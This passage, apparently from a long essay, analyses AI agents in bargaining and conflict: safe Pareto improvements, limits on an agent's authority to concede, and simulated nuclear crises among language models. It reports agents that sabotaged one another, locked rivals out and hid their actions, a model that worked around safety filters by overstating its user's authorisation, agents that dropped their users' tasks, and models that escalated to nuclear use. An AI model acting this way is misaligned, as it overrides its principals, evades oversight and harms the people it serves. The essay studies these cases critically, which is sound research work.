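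The sides may not need to inspect each other's code in advance. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study safe Pareto improvements built from promises that others can check afterwards, so a contract could penalise whoever broke a promise. Checking afterwards suits an agreement to honour a simulated fight better than it suits a surrogate goal. Anyone can see whether the loser handed over the prize, but an agent's refusal to give in to a single threat does not show whether it cared about the threat.

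### Whether cheaper conflict encourages larger demands

People with good insurance sometimes take more risks, and bargainers may do the same when failure becomes less harmful. An agent that would demand 60 per cent if failure meant war might demand 80 if it meant a simulation. Its counterpart would foresee this and might refuse to take part. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that could reassure the counterpart.

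Participation independence means the agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement. The counterpart then loses nothing by taking part, because staying out would not lower the demand.

Foreknowledge independence means that the agent makes the same demand it would have made if it had known its opponent would reject simulated conflict. An agent can meet the first condition without meeting this one. Suppose it expects most opponents to accept simulated conflict and so demands 60 per cent from everyone, although it would have demanded 50 from an opponent it knew would refuse. Its demand does not depend on whether the opponent takes part, but it is still higher because the agent expects failure to do less harm. If the agent then meets an opponent that demands 50 per cent and rejects simulations, the two will fight a real war that they would have avoided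 if the agent had demanded 50.

Researchers have not settled whether counterparts would insist on foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni finds the argument for it less clear, but notes that an improvement meeting this condition at least does no harm when others refuse to join. The condition may be hard to meet in practice. Oesterheld worries about someone who plans to hand their affairs over in 20 years to an AI with a surrogate goal and, because of that plan, makes riskier decisions until then.

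### Whether both sides would choose the same improvement

Two sides that both want a less harmful substitute for fighting may still disagree about which one to use. In the dispute over 100, B might propose a lottery that gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning instead of 70. A would average 60 and B 40, so both would do better than by fighting. But if A insists on a 70 per cent chance and B insists on 60, they will fight anyway.

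Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often this problem arises in 350,000 randomly generated two-player games in which each player had three to nine options. They compared improvements that change the agents' goals, as in the desert example, with improvements that use written tokens, as in their version of chicken. The table gives percentages of all games.

| Type of improvement | Games with an improvement | Only one side can gain | Both prefer the same one | They prefer different ones |
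|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed goals | 6.4 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Changed goals and side payments | 12.1 | 0 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Tokens | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Tokens and side payments | 46.3 | 33.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

Side payments make improvements more common, but they also give the players more to argue about. Random games are a poor guide to how often real negotiations would allow an improvement, but they show that the changes easiest to agree on may be available least often.

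*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how agents could avoid the worst conflicts without choosing one particular improvement in advance. Each side submits a program that can read the other's. A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their usual strategies. If the result is wasteful and the other program also renegotiates, the first program proposes an alternative that is at least as good for both sides.

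In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. If both assistants propose the third slot as a fallback, each principal gets 1.

Each program can list several fallbacks it would accept, and a shared rule chooses from those on both lists, which reduces the risk that proposals will not match. A program can safely list any fallback that is no better for the opponent than its own complete surrender, because the opponent then has no reason to be stubborn in the hope of reaching the fallback. If both programs do this, each side gets at least what it would have got by surrendering.

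In the chicken game with payoffs of 8, 5, 2 and −10, that guarantees each side at least 2. It does not prevent milder conflicts. If fighting over 100 is worth 35 to each side and surrendering is worth 0, both sides already get more from fighting than the guarantee gives them.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side would choose to take part under these conditions:

- Each side can read the other's program and check how it would have responded to different programs.
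- The sides choose their programs independently and know each other's payoffs.
- Neither side expects the other to bargain harder against a program because it offers fallbacks.
- A side that expects to do equally well either way prefers the program that accepts more fallbacks.
- Both use the same rule to choose among shared fallbacks, and adding options that are at least as good for both sides never leads the rule to a worse result for either.

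The most doubtful expectation is that opponents won't bargain harder when a program offers them a fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend it by arguing that a side gains nothing by punishing an offer that cannot hurt it. But in the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni accepts that the published program offers its fallback even to opponents that do bargain harder, which invites exploitation. Withdrawing the offer from such opponents seems to solve the problem, but nobody has confirmed this formally. Agents may also judge one another by crude signs, such as whether a program renegotiates at all, and bargain harder against every program that does.

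### Commitments that come too early

An agent that has bound itself to fight over a rejected demand cannot later agree to a simulation. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but worries that the AIs or their developers will first make hasty commitments that rule these improvements out.

Even a safety measure could create such a commitment. Developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs left no humans to ask, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and expects this to add very little risk. The developers would still have to trust the AI to recognise when the exception applied.

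A developer who plans to use a surrogate goal should probably install it before deciding how firmly the agent will bargain, because the order may affect how restrained the agent's demands are. An agent that already has a surrogate goal will be careful about demands that provoke threats against that goal, because it cares whether opponents carry out those threats. If the principal fixes the demands first, knowing that the harm will later fall on a surrogate goal, the principal has less reason to hold back.

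## The case for leaving concessions to the people agents represent

In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), some AI agents ended a conflict by giving up what their users had asked for. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model and told each to move the same Python backend (the part of a service that runs on a server) to a different programming language. The agents did not know about each other at first. The researchers carried out 120 four-hour runs for each model.

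The three tasks were incompatible, and every model soon took the other agents' work for deliberate obstruction. The agents sabotaged one another's programs, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. The runs ended in four ways:

- **Force:** one agent settled the matter by locking the others out of the system.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to go on taking part.
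- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on when the time ran out.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models, settled about 60 per cent of their runs by force, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*. They also left dozens of runs unsettled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached a settlement within two hours. Mythos 5 ended 98 per cent of its runs (about 118 of 120) in a truce.

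Those 118 include some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may take forceful action sooner.

The results cannot show how often agents clash in ordinary use. As the commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out, the researchers chose contradictory tasks and gave the agents full control of the machines, a combination that should be rare.

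### Ending a conflict and serving the principal

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to compare how well the program performed in each language. In one of these, the agent assigned to Rust expected Rust to win. Its reasoning described the contest as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and included a reminder not to be caught choosing measures that suited it. The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript lost and gracefully handed over the software.

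The three users' instructions conflicted, so at least two of them were bound to be disappointed. But none of them had agreed to settle the conflict by performance. A company might prefer a slower program in TypeScript because its staff already know the language, and the contest did not account for that. Whoever owned the backend might have preferred to leave it in Python.

Passive agents also dropped their users' instructions, without a contest. An agent that won by force may have delivered the language its user wanted, but through sabotage the user would probably have forbidden. The share of runs that ended in a truce therefore measures how often the agents stopped fighting, but is weak evidence of whether they did what their users would have chosen. The truces that served users best were probably those in which the agents stopped the damage and asked a human what to do next.

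In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson thinks it is important to know how readily agents will abandon their own task for one a group gives them. He worries that agents that defer strongly to a group will collude more easily. He also thinks training agents to resist exploitation may tie them more closely to their current goal and make them harder to correct. An agent can therefore fail its principal by giving up a task too easily or by refusing to let anyone change it.

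### Authority to concede

People have hired others to bargain for them for centuries, and the law allows these agents to give up only what their principals have authorised. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. An agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done.

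The Go and TypeScript agents would fail this test. Their users had asked for a particular language, and nothing in the experiment's description suggests that they would have accepted another because it performed better.

An agent's authority extends beyond explicit instructions to acts that the principal's words imply and acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Open Casebook, a site with teaching materials for law students, gives the example of a mechanic asked to repair a car's brakes. The mechanic doesn't need permission to pick up a particular socket, but cannot open a research laboratory to invent better brakes. Similarly, an agent told to buy a bicycle for up to $100 can raise its offer from $55 to $65 without asking, but cannot end a quarrel with the seller by promising that its principal will never bid on the seller's other belongings.

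Under the model rule in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a lawyer consults the client about methods but must accept the client's decision on whether to settle. The State Bar of Michigan explains that this holds even if the lawyer thinks an offer undervalues the claim.

The client also decides whether to turn an offer down. *Duty to Disclose All Settlement Offers*, in the New York Legal Ethics Reporter, cites a 1970 American Bar Association opinion that lawyers must tell their clients about every settlement offer, and adds that courts have punished lawyers who did not. An AI agent that rejects a good offer without telling its principal has made the principal's decision for them, as much as one that accepts a bad offer.

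Lawyers can still make small concessions on their own. The North Carolina State Bar's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* lets them agree to an opponent's reasonable requests if this does not prejudice the client's rights. The official comments on the model rule also allow a client to authorise specific steps at the outset, and the lawyer may rely on that permission unless circumstances change significantly. Liability insurance often goes further and gives the insurer the right to settle a claim even if the insured person objects.

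One reason to leave settlement to the client is that the lawyer's interests may differ. A lawyer who charges by the hour earns more from a long case, while one who takes a share of the winnings may prefer a quick settlement. Training may have made an AI agent too quick to concede, either to please the other side or to finish the job.

These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy, because the Restatement's definition requires the agent to be a person. Principals can still be held responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

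A principal may have to honour a concession it never authorised. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that this happens when the other side reasonably believes the agent has authority, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. If a company presents a program to customers as its sales negotiator but keeps the discount limit secret, a customer might reasonably believe the program can offer a discount above the limit. That belief is much harder to defend if the company publishes the limit.

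### How limited authority affects the bargaining

Publishing the limit can also get the principal better terms. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compares a government that is free to make any deal it likes with one whose legislature has fixed its position by law. Foreign negotiators have less reason to press the second government for concessions if they can see that the legislature will not meet again in time to change the law.

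For example, a software licence might be worth $10,000 to the buyer, while the seller would accept anything above $6,000. Two agents with full authority might agree on $8,000. If the buyer's agent can pay no more than $7,000, and the seller knows that nobody can raise the limit before the sale closes, the seller does best to take $7,000. But the seller can use the same tactic and forbid its own agent to accept less than $9,000. Then there is no deal, and the two sides lose the $4,000 they could have shared.

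Principals can also choose delegates who are tougher than they are. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) study how owners of competing companies choose to pay their managers. Two companies might, for example, each have costs of 40 per unit, in a market where the price is 160 minus the total number of units they sell.

1. If both managers maximise profit, each company makes 40 units and earns 1,600.
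2. If one owner pays its manager partly for sales, that manager produces more. The other company does best to cut its own output. The first owner's profit can rise to 1,800, while the other's falls to 900.
3. If both owners do this, each company makes 48 units and earns 1,152.

Each owner does better with an aggressive manager whatever the other owner chooses, but when both use one, both end up with less than if neither had. Principals who all pick the toughest available AI agent could end up worse off in the same way.

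A tough delegate helps only if the other side responds by retreating. Fershtman and Judd find that when companies compete by setting prices instead of quantities, owners want managers who care less about sales. Such a manager charges more, which encourages the competitor to charge more too. The model also assumes each side can see how the other pays its manager. A principal can make an AI agent tougher with one line of private instructions, but an opponent who cannot see that line has no reason to give way.

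Letting an agent refer offers to the person it represents weakens the advantage of limited authority. If the seller of the licence knows that the buyer's agent can phone the buyer, she can refuse $7,000 and tell the agent to call. The buyer can keep some of that advantage by announcing that it will answer only once, with a yes or no to a complete written offer.

### Where referral runs into trouble

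Asking people to approve every concession takes time. If a retailer's agents negotiate with 2,000 suppliers and ask staff to approve three concessions to each, staff who spend five minutes on each request will need 500 hours. They will probably start approving requests without reading them.

The agent can save its questions for decisions where a mistake would be expensive. Let *r* be the cost of asking, including the delay, *p* the probability that the agent would choose wrongly on its own, and *L* the loss from a wrong choice. If the principal would choose correctly, referral is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *r*. If asking costs $10 and the agent would be wrong 5 per cent of the time, it should refer decisions where a mistake would cost more than $200. The $65 bicycle in *Project Deal*, where agents closed deals without referral, falls well below that threshold. For an agent that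 is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to $1,000.

Some losses also grow while the agent waits for an answer. In Anthropic's experiment, if an agent had stopped work to ask for help, another agent could have replaced its program in the meantime. A standstill solves this if all the agents observe it. They could put the Python version back into service, keep copies of their own work and leave the shared machine alone until someone replies. If one agent ignores the standstill, the others can still report that agent and protect their copies, though they may lose time.

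The agent needs a default, chosen beforehand by its principal, for when nobody answers its request for a decision. If the default is to concede, an opponent who learns this will make demands when the principal is unlikely to answer. If the default is to refuse, a short deadline works against the opponent, because nobody who could agree will be available before it passes. Refusing is a worse default when there is no opponent to deter, as when a faulty program is about to delete shared files. A small emergency budget would let the agent prevent irreparable damage. An opponent might fake an emergency to get at the budget, but could take no more than it holds.

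Threats are the hardest case for referral. Even a principal who would have chosen in advance to refuse threats may well give in once one arrives, so an attacker who knows that the agent refers every threat can expect to reach someone more likely to give in than the agent. It is usually better for the principal to set a policy on threats before any arrive, have the agent apply it, and ask only for a report of each threat. The principal could still decide how to respond to the gravest threats itself, but attackers who found this out would have a reason to make graver threats.

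Opponents can exploit referral in less dramatic ways too:

- An opponent's agent can agree to $65, claim that it has to check with its principal, and come back asking for $60. The other agent can prevent this by treating its own concessions as provisional until both principals have approved the deal.
- If an agent may concede up to $50 without asking, an opponent can ask for $45 ten times and collect $450. The limit should therefore apply to the total that the agent concedes to each opponent.
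- An opponent can say that the principal has already approved the concession. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, found that it accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The agent should check such claims with the principal through a channel the opponent cannot use.

Finally, the principal may want a fight that would mostly hurt other people. In the chicken game described earlier, an agent that is 85 per cent sure its opponent will yield should stand firm, because the average payoff is 5.3 for standing firm and 4.55 for yielding. But if a crash would also impose a loss of 20 on bystanders, counting that loss lowers the average for standing firm to 2.3, which is worse than yielding. A principal who ignores the bystanders will still choose to stand firm, so referring the decision to the principal doesn't protect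 them.

Legal ethics deals with this by limiting what a client can order. The Texas rule in University of Houston Law Center's *Rule 1.02 Scope and Objectives of Representation* lets the client decide on settlement offers but forbids lawyers to assist conduct they know to be criminal or fraudulent. An AI agent could work under a similar limit. Its principal could turn down any settlement but could not make the agent sabotage the other side's systems.

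An agent that refuses to fight in this way should not then surrender what is in dispute. It can stop, explain why, and let the principal find another lawful way to pursue the claim. The limit does not cover every harm to bystanders, since a long price war or lawsuit can be legal and still hurt people who had no say in it. Developers would have to decide how much weight their agents give to such harm, and a principal may reasonably object if an agent gives up a lawful advantage to protect strangers.

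### Which concessions to refer

A workable division would let agents make small, reversible concessions within the range their principals have set. The table applies this to the most common decisions.

| Subject | The agent may decide alone | The agent should refer |
|---|---|---|
| Price and terms | Concessions within the principal's range, up to a total for each opponent | Anything beyond the range or the total |
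| The task | How and in what order to do the work | Dropping, reducing or replacing the task |
| Settling a dispute | Discussing options and proposing a method | Promising to accept the result of a contest, lottery or arbitration |
| Conflict | Stopping and undoing its own harmful acts, or joining a short standstill | Starting or continuing a lawful fight that could cost more than a set amount |
| Information | Explaining its task, if the task is not confidential | Revealing passwords, customer lists or the principal's highest price |
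| Offers | Rejecting offers that the principal has already ruled out | Rejecting any other serious offer |
| Threats | Applying the principal's policy and reporting the threat | Any exception to the policy |

The range in the first row can include a concession rule like those of Zeuthen or Faratin and colleagues, so the agent does not have to ask before each concession. Referral is also compatible with simulated conflict if the principal has agreed beforehand to honour the result.

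In the Anthropic experiment, this division would have let the agents do everything the best truces involved without asking anyone. They could have stopped the sabotage, removed the harmful code and described the conflict. They could also have compared the three versions and sent the results to their users. They would have needed permission only to treat the winner as final. Someone with authority over the backend should give that permission, because three users who each want a different language could repeat the agents' dispute.

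An agent may also misjudge its own authority. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 internally, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* therefore recommends setting limits in software that the agents cannot rewrite. That software would restrict what each agent can change, halt the work when instructions conflict, and have someone other than the agents judge whether the task is complete.

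Putting another agent in charge is not enough. In a separate Anthropic experiment, groups of agents built computer games, and naming one agent chief executive made little difference. The commentary attributes this to the chief executive's lack of real powers, since it could not cancel work, control a budget or refer unclear questions to a human. By contrast, a payment account that rejects any transfer above $100 holds the agent to that limit even when the agent has misread its instructions.

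## Whether threats and firmness make AI opponents back down

An agent that stands firm is counting on its opponent to back down. The most detailed test of whether AI opponents do so is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. Threats usually failed to make the other side retreat. Yet GPT-5.2, the most restrained of the three in games without a deadline, lost all of those games against the other two.

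### How the nuclear crisis simulation worked

Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly stated what it intended to do and privately chose its action, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's statement and action only afterwards.

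The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne also scored each action for aggressiveness but did not show the models the scores.

| Type of action | Options | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender | 8 | −5 to −95 |
| Return to the starting position | 1 | 0 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear signals and threats | 4 | 125 to 350 |
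| Limited nuclear strikes and threats against cities | 5 | 450 to 950 |
| Full nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 1 | 1,000 |

After each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and gained more if the gap between the two actions was large. A lead of five points won the game outright. Otherwise, whoever was ahead at the end won.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action of 125 or above, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps more aggressive. The opponent saw the new action but could not see that it was an accident.

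### How opponents responded to threats

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. The models sometimes became less aggressive, but a state that stops its nuclear strikes and keeps fighting with tanks has not given up any of its demands.

Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up, and after 18 per cent of actions at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. An appendix that counts only 28 such strike-level actions gives the second figure as 14 per cent.

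Explicit threats, of the form "if you do this, I will do that", did about as well. Payne counted 285 of them, and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out. Claude made only 34 but was more likely to follow through. Claude's threats led to de-escalation 29 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for GPT-5.2's. The gap should have been much larger if a threat's success depends on whether the other side believes it, as Schelling argued. But with only 34 threats from Claude, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of ten points.

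Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The figures for explicit threats do not quite establish this, because the 73 per cent that failed include cases in which the opponent carried on as before. Payne also does not report how often opponents de-escalated after milder moves, which we would need to know to judge the effect of nuclear threats. If that rate was 10 per cent, the threats helped, but if it was 40 per cent, they made matters worse.

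Games in which a model played against itself suggest that credibility alone does not prevent escalation. Claude's opponents often rated it highly credible, but when Claude played itself, the crisis reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and ended in outright victory on turn 7. GPT-5.2 was seen as similarly credible, yet its game against itself ran for the full 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Each copy could trust the other to act as expected, which meant restraint for GPT-5.2 and escalation for Claude.

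Accidents, of which there were 46 across 18 of the 21 games, made it harder for either side to judge the other's intentions. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression, much as frightened states do in Jervis's spiral model.

### How restraint lost and escalation won

The study's best evidence for firmness comes from GPT-5.2. Nine games had no deadline beyond the general 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves.

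| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would hold back and then did. Its opponents worked out that they could escalate against it at little risk. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was probably interpreting its restraint as weakness, but it kept holding back and lost. Its larger nuclear arsenal did not help, because its opponents did not expect GPT-5.2 to use it.

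Claude was less predictable. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. When it chose more aggressive actions, it usually went further than it had announced. It also took advantage of an opponent's restraint at least once, in a game against Gemini. Claude opened by returning to the starting position, and Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then escalated gradually and won.

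GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. The average value of its actions rose from 78 to 200, and it reached the level of nuclear strikes in all eight of these games, compared with one of its six games without a deadline. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, so Claude thought its opponent's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won immediately. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn, but it used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

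Claude did not back down in either game. The scoring rule gave territory to the more aggressive side, and the game ended before Claude could respond. GPT-5.2's record therefore supports one argument for firmness, that opponents will exploit an agent they expect to yield, but it is much weaker evidence that opponents will yield to a firm agent.

The contrast between GPT-5.2's results with and without deadlines is also based on only 12 games. If its six wins had fallen at random among them, all six would have been in the eight deadline games about 3 per cent of the time, so pure luck is unlikely. The opponents may explain part of the contrast, because three of the four games without a deadline were against Claude, the strongest player, while five of the eight deadline games were against Gemini, the weakest. But GPT-5.2 also beat Claude in all three of their deadline games, so the opponents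 can't be the whole explanation.

### What the game rewarded

Payne calls the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that models may learn to escalate but not to capitulate during training, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. However, the game also gave them reasons not to concede.

First, the instructions stressed the dangers of backing down. In one scenario, allied nations had said they would reconsider their security commitments if the model's state appeared weak. In another, the model was told that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A third warned a declining power that backing down would bring challenges from around the world. When Claude played that kind of scenario against itself, it identified a dangerous spiral between the two sides but still escalated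 sharply, on the grounds that conceding would show rivals everywhere that pressure worked. That looks like an aversion to conceding, but the reasoning also closely matches the instructions.

Second, a side that conceded lost territory and got nothing in return. Suppose the opponent launches an all-out conventional war, which has a value of 100. A state that responds by returning to the starting position is 100 points less aggressive than its opponent. One that makes a limited withdrawal, at −38, is 138 points less aggressive and loses more territory. The two sides had no way to agree on a division of the territory and stop, so after any concession short of complete surrender, the game continued with the conceding side further behind. Fearon argues that some settlement is better for both sides than fighting, but the rules allowed none, and every game produced a winner.

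The scoring explains the lack of large withdrawals better than the lack of small ones. The models never made a symbolic gesture (−5), though it would have given up hardly more ground than returning to the starting position, which they did 45 times. If they had no aversion to conceding, they might have tried a gesture at least once, though a gesture has little point when it cannot lead to a deal.

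The rules also favoured the first use of nuclear weapons. A threat against cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, and before that it counted for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat.

Payne acknowledges that the effect of deadlines is hard to isolate, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. The scenarios without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power. Those with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, which might make a model more aggressive even with unlimited time. But Payne mentions earlier rounds in which the expected-attack scenario had no enforced deadline and GPT-5.2 still held back, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

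Accidents distort the tournament's most alarming result, that three actions reached the top of the scale, a full nuclear attack. Gemini chose this once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents turned its final warning in one game and its series of tactical strikes in another into full nuclear attacks. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and that Payne's totals count the results as the models' own behaviour. The post also points out that 95 per cent of games included a nuclear strike or worse, but even the most aggressive model went that far in at most 11 per cent of its actions. But the accidents cannot explain the missing concessions, because they affected only nuclear-level actions.

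### Similar crises with different rules

Another simulated crisis produced much less escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame they ran at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson changed the game twice:

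1. In the original version, both sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but found a way to avoid war.
2. When one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, the two again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.
3. When that side also received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed.

League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets, not from the models. Unlike Payne's game, theirs let players set their own aims and write their own moves, and they say they do not know which of these changes mattered. They also ran each version only a few times.

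RUSI's article *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by the researcher Leo Keay, also reports milder results. Keay gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from human wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Over hundreds of runs, the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining after severe damage, and decisive victories were rare. Keay gives no figures, so it is hard to say how much his results differ from Payne's, but his simulations, unlike Payne's, could end in a stalemate.

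Language may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English. In related tests, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

### How often models choose threats in a single decision

A tournament of 21 games can't show whether a model would act the same way if it played again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the scenario described the danger, then gave each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The eight included GPT-5.2 and newer Claude and Gemini models than Payne had used.

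In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never recommended it.

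The models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent, with full agreement on 72 per cent of prompts, and DeepSeek the least, with 25 per cent. This inconsistency is a reason for caution about Payne's tournament, where two models often met only once in a given scenario.

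A model's firmness depended partly on which country it advised. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear options was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy. Jensen and colleagues read a sample of answers closely, and a quarter of those advising China mentioned its commitment not to use nuclear weapons first.

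Pressure had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear options by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 8.3 for DeepSeek, but had no statistically significant effect on five of the eight models. GPT-5.2's shift was in the same direction as in Payne's deadline games, but much smaller.

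Because these scenarios involved one decision and no opponent that could respond, they show how readily models recommend threats but not whether threats work. A state can also decline to escalate without giving anything up, so "no escalation" is not the same as conceding.

Some evidence about concessions comes from a rerun of a sample of the study's prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises and 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14 arms control cases, the model proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. Payne's list of options had no conditional concessions such as "we will withdraw if you do". Models that refused to concede unconditionally might have accepted an exchange.

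### Games of attack or wait

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) modeled a crisis with almost no detail. In each period, two agents independently chose to attack or wait, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking while the other waited, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and waiting while the other attacked.

Chupilkin ran this game in four versions. In the basic version, the agents did not know how many periods there would be. Each of the other versions changed one thing: it added a third agent, told the agents there would be exactly ten periods, or let them send each other public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack. The figures for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences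 that Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic game, but at least one of its two copies attacked in every game with a known end. All the games had a maximum of ten periods, so the only difference was whether the agents knew about this limit. This comparison is therefore a cleaner test of a time limit than Payne's tournament. Many of the agents reasoned backwards from the end. An agent has nothing to lose by attacking in the last period, so there is no point in restraint in the period before it, and so on back to the start. Three-quarters of the games with a known end finished in the first period.

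Messages reduced attacks even though nothing forced the agents to keep their word. Some GPT-5 agents proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, which would remove the fear of a surprise attack. Another replied to a friendly proposal by saying that it was attacking now. With messages, only one side attacked in 79 per cent of the remaining conflicts, compared with 48 per cent in the basic game, so messages seem to have been best at preventing attacks by both sides at once.

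The results provide little evidence about whether firmness makes an opponent yield because, unlike in chicken, an agent that expects an attack does better by attacking too. An attack also ended the game, so no agent could back down after one. The experiment does show how much the same model's behaviour can change with the rules. Claude Sonnet looked peaceful in the basic games but aggressive in the games with a known end.

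### Earlier wargames with language models

Researchers had found signs of escalation before Payne's study. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and diplomatic decisions for invented nations, while another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated early in the simulation, sometimes suddenly, but that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. Xu and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with 12 newer models.

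Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players make the same choices as the models, so it is hard to say whether people would have conceded more often than the models did in Payne's game.

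### Separating an aversion to conceding from the game's incentives

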